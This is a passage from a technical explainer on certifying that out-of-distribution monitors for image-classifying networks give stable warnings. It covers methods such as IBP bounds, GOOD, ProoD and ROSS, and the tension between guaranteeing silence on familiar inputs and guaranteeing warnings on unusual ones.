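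The engineer can also look for the largest r that still gives a stable result. For (0.60, 0.03), the warning is stable for every r below 0.07.

A stable warning proves more than Lemma 1 does. If the perturbation layer is the input and the monitor has a single stored set, no training input can lie within Δ + r of the new input. Otherwise some input would lie within Δ of the training input and within r of the new one, and by Lemma 1 the monitor would be silent there. The stable warning on (0.9, 0.2) therefore rules out training inputs within 0.2. A stable silence still doesn't mean that an input is familiar, as (0, 1) shows.

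For pattern monitors, the program turns the bounds into a word with don't-care bits. Silence is stable if the stored set contains every pattern that matches the word, and a warning is stable if the set contains none of them. The program can check both conditions on the decision diagram, but it has to follow both edges at every don't-care bit, so it may visit many more nodes than in an ordinary lookup. If the monitor has one set per class, the program also needs bounds on the class scores, as it does for Lemma 1.

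### What the check costs

With IBP, the check takes about as much computation as two extra runs of the network up to the monitored layer. Many vehicles probably have enough computing power for that. CROWN, which computes symbolic bounds, needed 3.6 seconds per image on one processor core, which is 36 times the time available at ten images per second. Graphics processors and a single fixed radius would reduce this.

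IBP is faster than the symbolic method, but it can fail to prove a warning stable when the symbolic method succeeds. For (0.9, 0.2), IBP gives z₂ the interval [0.5, 1.3], which just touches the box, so the warning is undecided. As a compromise, the engineer could use IBP for the hidden layers and the symbolic method only for the neuron furthest outside the box. The engineer could also run the check only when the monitor warns, which lowers the average load but not the time each check takes.

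When a check is slow, the image it checked is already out of date by the time the result arrives. Henzinger and colleagues solved this in their satellite monitor by extending each guarantee two observation periods further into the future, but camera images are much harder to predict.

The check needs no bound propagation at run time if the engineer knows how fast each neuron can change. With Kⱼ as defined earlier, a warning is stable if some neuron j lies outside the box by more than Kⱼr, and a silence is stable if every neuron j lies inside by at least Kⱼr. *EcoDefender* (2025) states the same kind of rule for a detector of unusual network traffic, where a warning is stable if the score exceeds the threshold by more than the rate of change times the radius.

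The difficulty is again finding a small enough Kⱼ. In the example, z₂ exceeds its limit by 0.4 at (0.9, 0.2). The true rate of 2 requires a margin of more than 0.2, so the warning passes, but the rate of 4 calculated from the weights requires more than 0.4, so it narrowly fails. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys networks designed to avoid this problem by building in a known maximum rate of change. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) builds a detector of unusual inputs from such a network, but an engineer would have to replace an existing network to monitor it this way.

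### Other ways to test stability

Some verification methods work backwards from an output to the inputs that can cause it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes an outer region that contains all inputs leading to a given set of outputs, and uses it to detect unusual inputs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) also computes an inner region in which every input leads to those outputs. If those outputs are the ones a detector accepts, it is certain to accept every input in the inner region and reject every input outside the outer region. Inputs between the two remain undecided.

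An engineer could compute such an outer region before deployment, then prove a warning stable by measuring how far the new input is from the region. However, Björklund and colleagues point out that methods that divide up the input space become intractable for images. Their own method divides the cases by neuron instead, but they demonstrate detecting unusual inputs only in two dimensions.

A much simpler option is to watch for verdicts that actually flip. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that compares each new decision with all earlier ones and reports any earlier input that was close to the new one but led to a different decision. On a vehicle, this could reveal a warning that disappears between two nearly identical frames. The monitor can't detect a flip that would have happened on an image the camera never recorded.

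### GOOD: bounds around unusual inputs

The run-time check tests whether a warning is stable but does not make it stable. Researchers have tried to train networks whose warnings are stable from the start, but with a different kind of detector, which warns when the classifier's confidence (the probability it assigns to its most likely class) is low.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. It uses IBP to limit the confidence in a whole neighbourhood of each unusual training image. For each pair of classes, the program bounds how far one class score can exceed the other within the neighbourhood. If D is the largest of these bounds, training minimizes

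classification loss on familiar images + κ · average of log(D²/2 + 1) over unusual images

where κ sets the weight of the second part. If D is zero, the network gives all classes the same probability throughout the neighbourhood. The logarithm is there because D can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss.

One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, shown to networks that had learned ten other classes. A network trained on unusual images but without bounds gave it low confidence, but changing each pixel by at most 0.01 made the network overconfident. A GOOD network's confidence on the same photograph provably stays below 22.7% for any change within that limit, where 10% is the lowest possible value with ten classes.

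The unusual training images came from a collection of 50 million small photographs. Some showed objects from the familiar classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowered confidence on familiar images. A variant called GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the neighbourhood bound only to the 80% of unusual images where it is easiest to satisfy, while GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all of them.

### ProoD: a separate certified network

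GOOD requires a classifier that IBP can bound well, which in practice means a fairly shallow one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction by leaving the classifier unbounded and adding a small second network, the discriminator. It estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. With K classes, the combined system, ProoD, gives each class the probability

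q · (classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K

If q is small, the result is close to 1/K for every class, whatever the classifier outputs. An upper bound on q therefore limits the confidence of the whole system. For example, if there are ten classes and IBP proves that q stays below 0.2 in a neighbourhood, the confidence there stays below 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28.

The discriminator learns to give familiar images a high q and unusual ones a low q. For unusual images, training uses the IBP upper bound on q over the neighbourhood instead of the actual output, but it uses no bounds around familiar images. The discriminator has only five layers apart from pooling, so its bounds stay tight. The classifier can be any depth.

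The table shows results for both methods. The ordinary score is the chance, in percent, that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unusual one. The guaranteed score is calculated the same way, except that each unusual image is given the highest confidence that IBP can't rule out in its neighbourhood. Networks trained without bounds have a guaranteed score of 0.

| Method | Familiar images | Radius | Accuracy (normal training) | Unusual images | Ordinary score | Guaranteed score |
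|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₁₀₀ | Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Clothing | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Letters | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | House numbers | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0% (95.0%) | House numbers | 98.3 | 53.3 |
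| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.2% (77.4%) | House numbers | 91.5 | 19.7 |
| ProoD | Animals (from ImageNet) | 0.01 | 97.3% (96.3%) | Flowers | 96.9 | 57.5 |

Neither method loses much accuracy compared with normal training of the same classifier. GOOD's main drawback on CIFAR-10 is that it is restricted to a weaker classifier, about five points less accurate than the one ProoD can use. Using all the neighbourhood bounds on CIFAR-10 also harms ordinary detection. GOOD₁₀₀ raised the guaranteed score against CIFAR-100 from 42.3 to 54.2, but the ordinary score fell to 70.0, compared with 84.3 for a normally trained network.

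The guaranteed scores average over all possible thresholds, so they are a poor guide to how a detector performs at one fixed threshold. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) set the threshold so that each detector accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 0.01, GOOD could then guarantee a warning for about 28% of unusual images on average, while ProoD, whose guarantee barely reduces its ordinary performance, could guarantee none.

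### What newer detectors achieve

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) still presented GOOD and ProoD as the examples of certified detection. Newer methods rely more on random noise than on IBP.

Franco and colleagues put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. The combined detector, DISTRO, resisted attacks much better than ProoD, with an average score under attack of 83.2 on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.2. The guaranteed score for per-pixel changes stayed the same because it still depended on ProoD's discriminator.

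They also certify the detector by a second method, which runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. This method works with any classifier, but it limits the total size of the change rather than the change per pixel, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the average output over the noisy copies, not to a single run of the network. A vehicle processing ten images per second would need 100,000 network runs per second.

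*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that needs only 25 noisy copies. ROSS takes the median of an existing detector's scores and also measures how much they vary, since scores tend to vary more for unusual images. The table shows the best-performing version on CIFAR-10 when an attacker changes the unusual images to avoid a warning.

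| Largest change per pixel | Existing detector | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| 4/255 | 43.5 | 74.6 |
| 8/255 | 17.9 | 58.8 |

ROSS did about equally well when the attacker changed familiar images to cause false alarms. These figures don't guarantee the result for any particular image. A better attack might also lower them, because the attacks targeted the existing detector's score rather than ROSS. At 8/255 on CIFAR-100, even ROSS scored below 50, which is worse than chance.

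Certified methods from 2026 mostly address related problems. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses noisy copies to certify anomaly detection in sequences of measurements. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies the detection of images altered by an attacker, not of unaltered images that show something unfamiliar. Strong guarantees that warnings stay stable under per-pixel changes to camera images still seem to be missing.

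### Why one stored set can't maximize both

Cheng's construction computes bounds around familiar inputs to prevent false alarms, while GOOD computes the same kind of bounds around unusual inputs to preserve warnings. Cheng's method needs no unusual examples and leaves the network unchanged, whereas GOOD and ProoD need a large collection of unusual images and additional training.

Guaranteeing silence around familiar inputs limits how far warnings can be guaranteed around unusual ones. Suppose the largest difference in any coordinate between a familiar input and an unusual one is d. If the silence is stable within radius a of the familiar input and the warning is stable within radius b of the unusual one, then a + b must be smaller than d. Otherwise the two neighbourhoods share an input, and the monitor would have to both warn and stay silent on it. For example, A = (0.6, 0.2) and (0.60, 0.03)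 are 0.17 apart, so a monitor that guarantees silence within 0.1 of A can keep the warning stable only for radii below 0.07.

The network can make the conflict worse. Lemma 1 prevents the monitor from warning even on the earlier input R = (0.05, 0.80), although R is 0.25 away from B, which should be far enough for both guarantees to hold.

Enlarging the stored set preserves every stable silence and may add more, but it may remove stable warnings and cannot add any. The table shows this effect in the example for r = 0.1, as shares of all inputs between 0 and 1. A verdict counts as stable in the table if it cannot change, whether or not a check could prove this.

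| | Plain box | Robust box, symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable silence | 0% | 4% |
| Silence that a small change can break | 3% | 27% |
| Warning that a small change can silence | 28% | 28% |
| Stable warning | 69% | 41% |

The gain in stable silence looks small, but it includes A and B, where the engineer most wants it. In exchange, the robust box loses 28 percentage points of stable warnings.

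Treating undecided results as warnings does not resolve the conflict either. The input (0.65, 0.15) is undecided at r = 0.1 but only 0.05 away from A, so a warning there would violate Lemma 1.

Experiments with trained detectors show the same conflict. Franco and colleagues tested ATOM, a detector trained to keep flagging unusual images after they are altered. It classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255. They explain that any slight change to an image activates ATOM's output for unusual inputs.

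In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on a two-dimensional example to see how the boundary moves. Altering the familiar points during training widened the accepted region around them, while altering the unusual points narrowed it near those points. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness "may be at odds with each other".

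Their own detector, ATD, trains on both kinds of altered images. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255, it scored 94.3 without an attack, 83.7 when only familiar images were attacked, 86.2 when only unusual ones were, and 69.3 when both were. None of the detectors they compared it with scored above 42 when both were attacked. ATD did far better, but it comes without a guarantee.

Training can reduce the conflict if it moves the activations of familiar and unusual inputs further apart. An engineer could adapt GOOD's objective to an activation monitor by penalizing overlap between the stored box and the bounds around unusual training images. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it couldn't help with familiar and unusual inputs whose neighbourhoods already overlap in pixel space.
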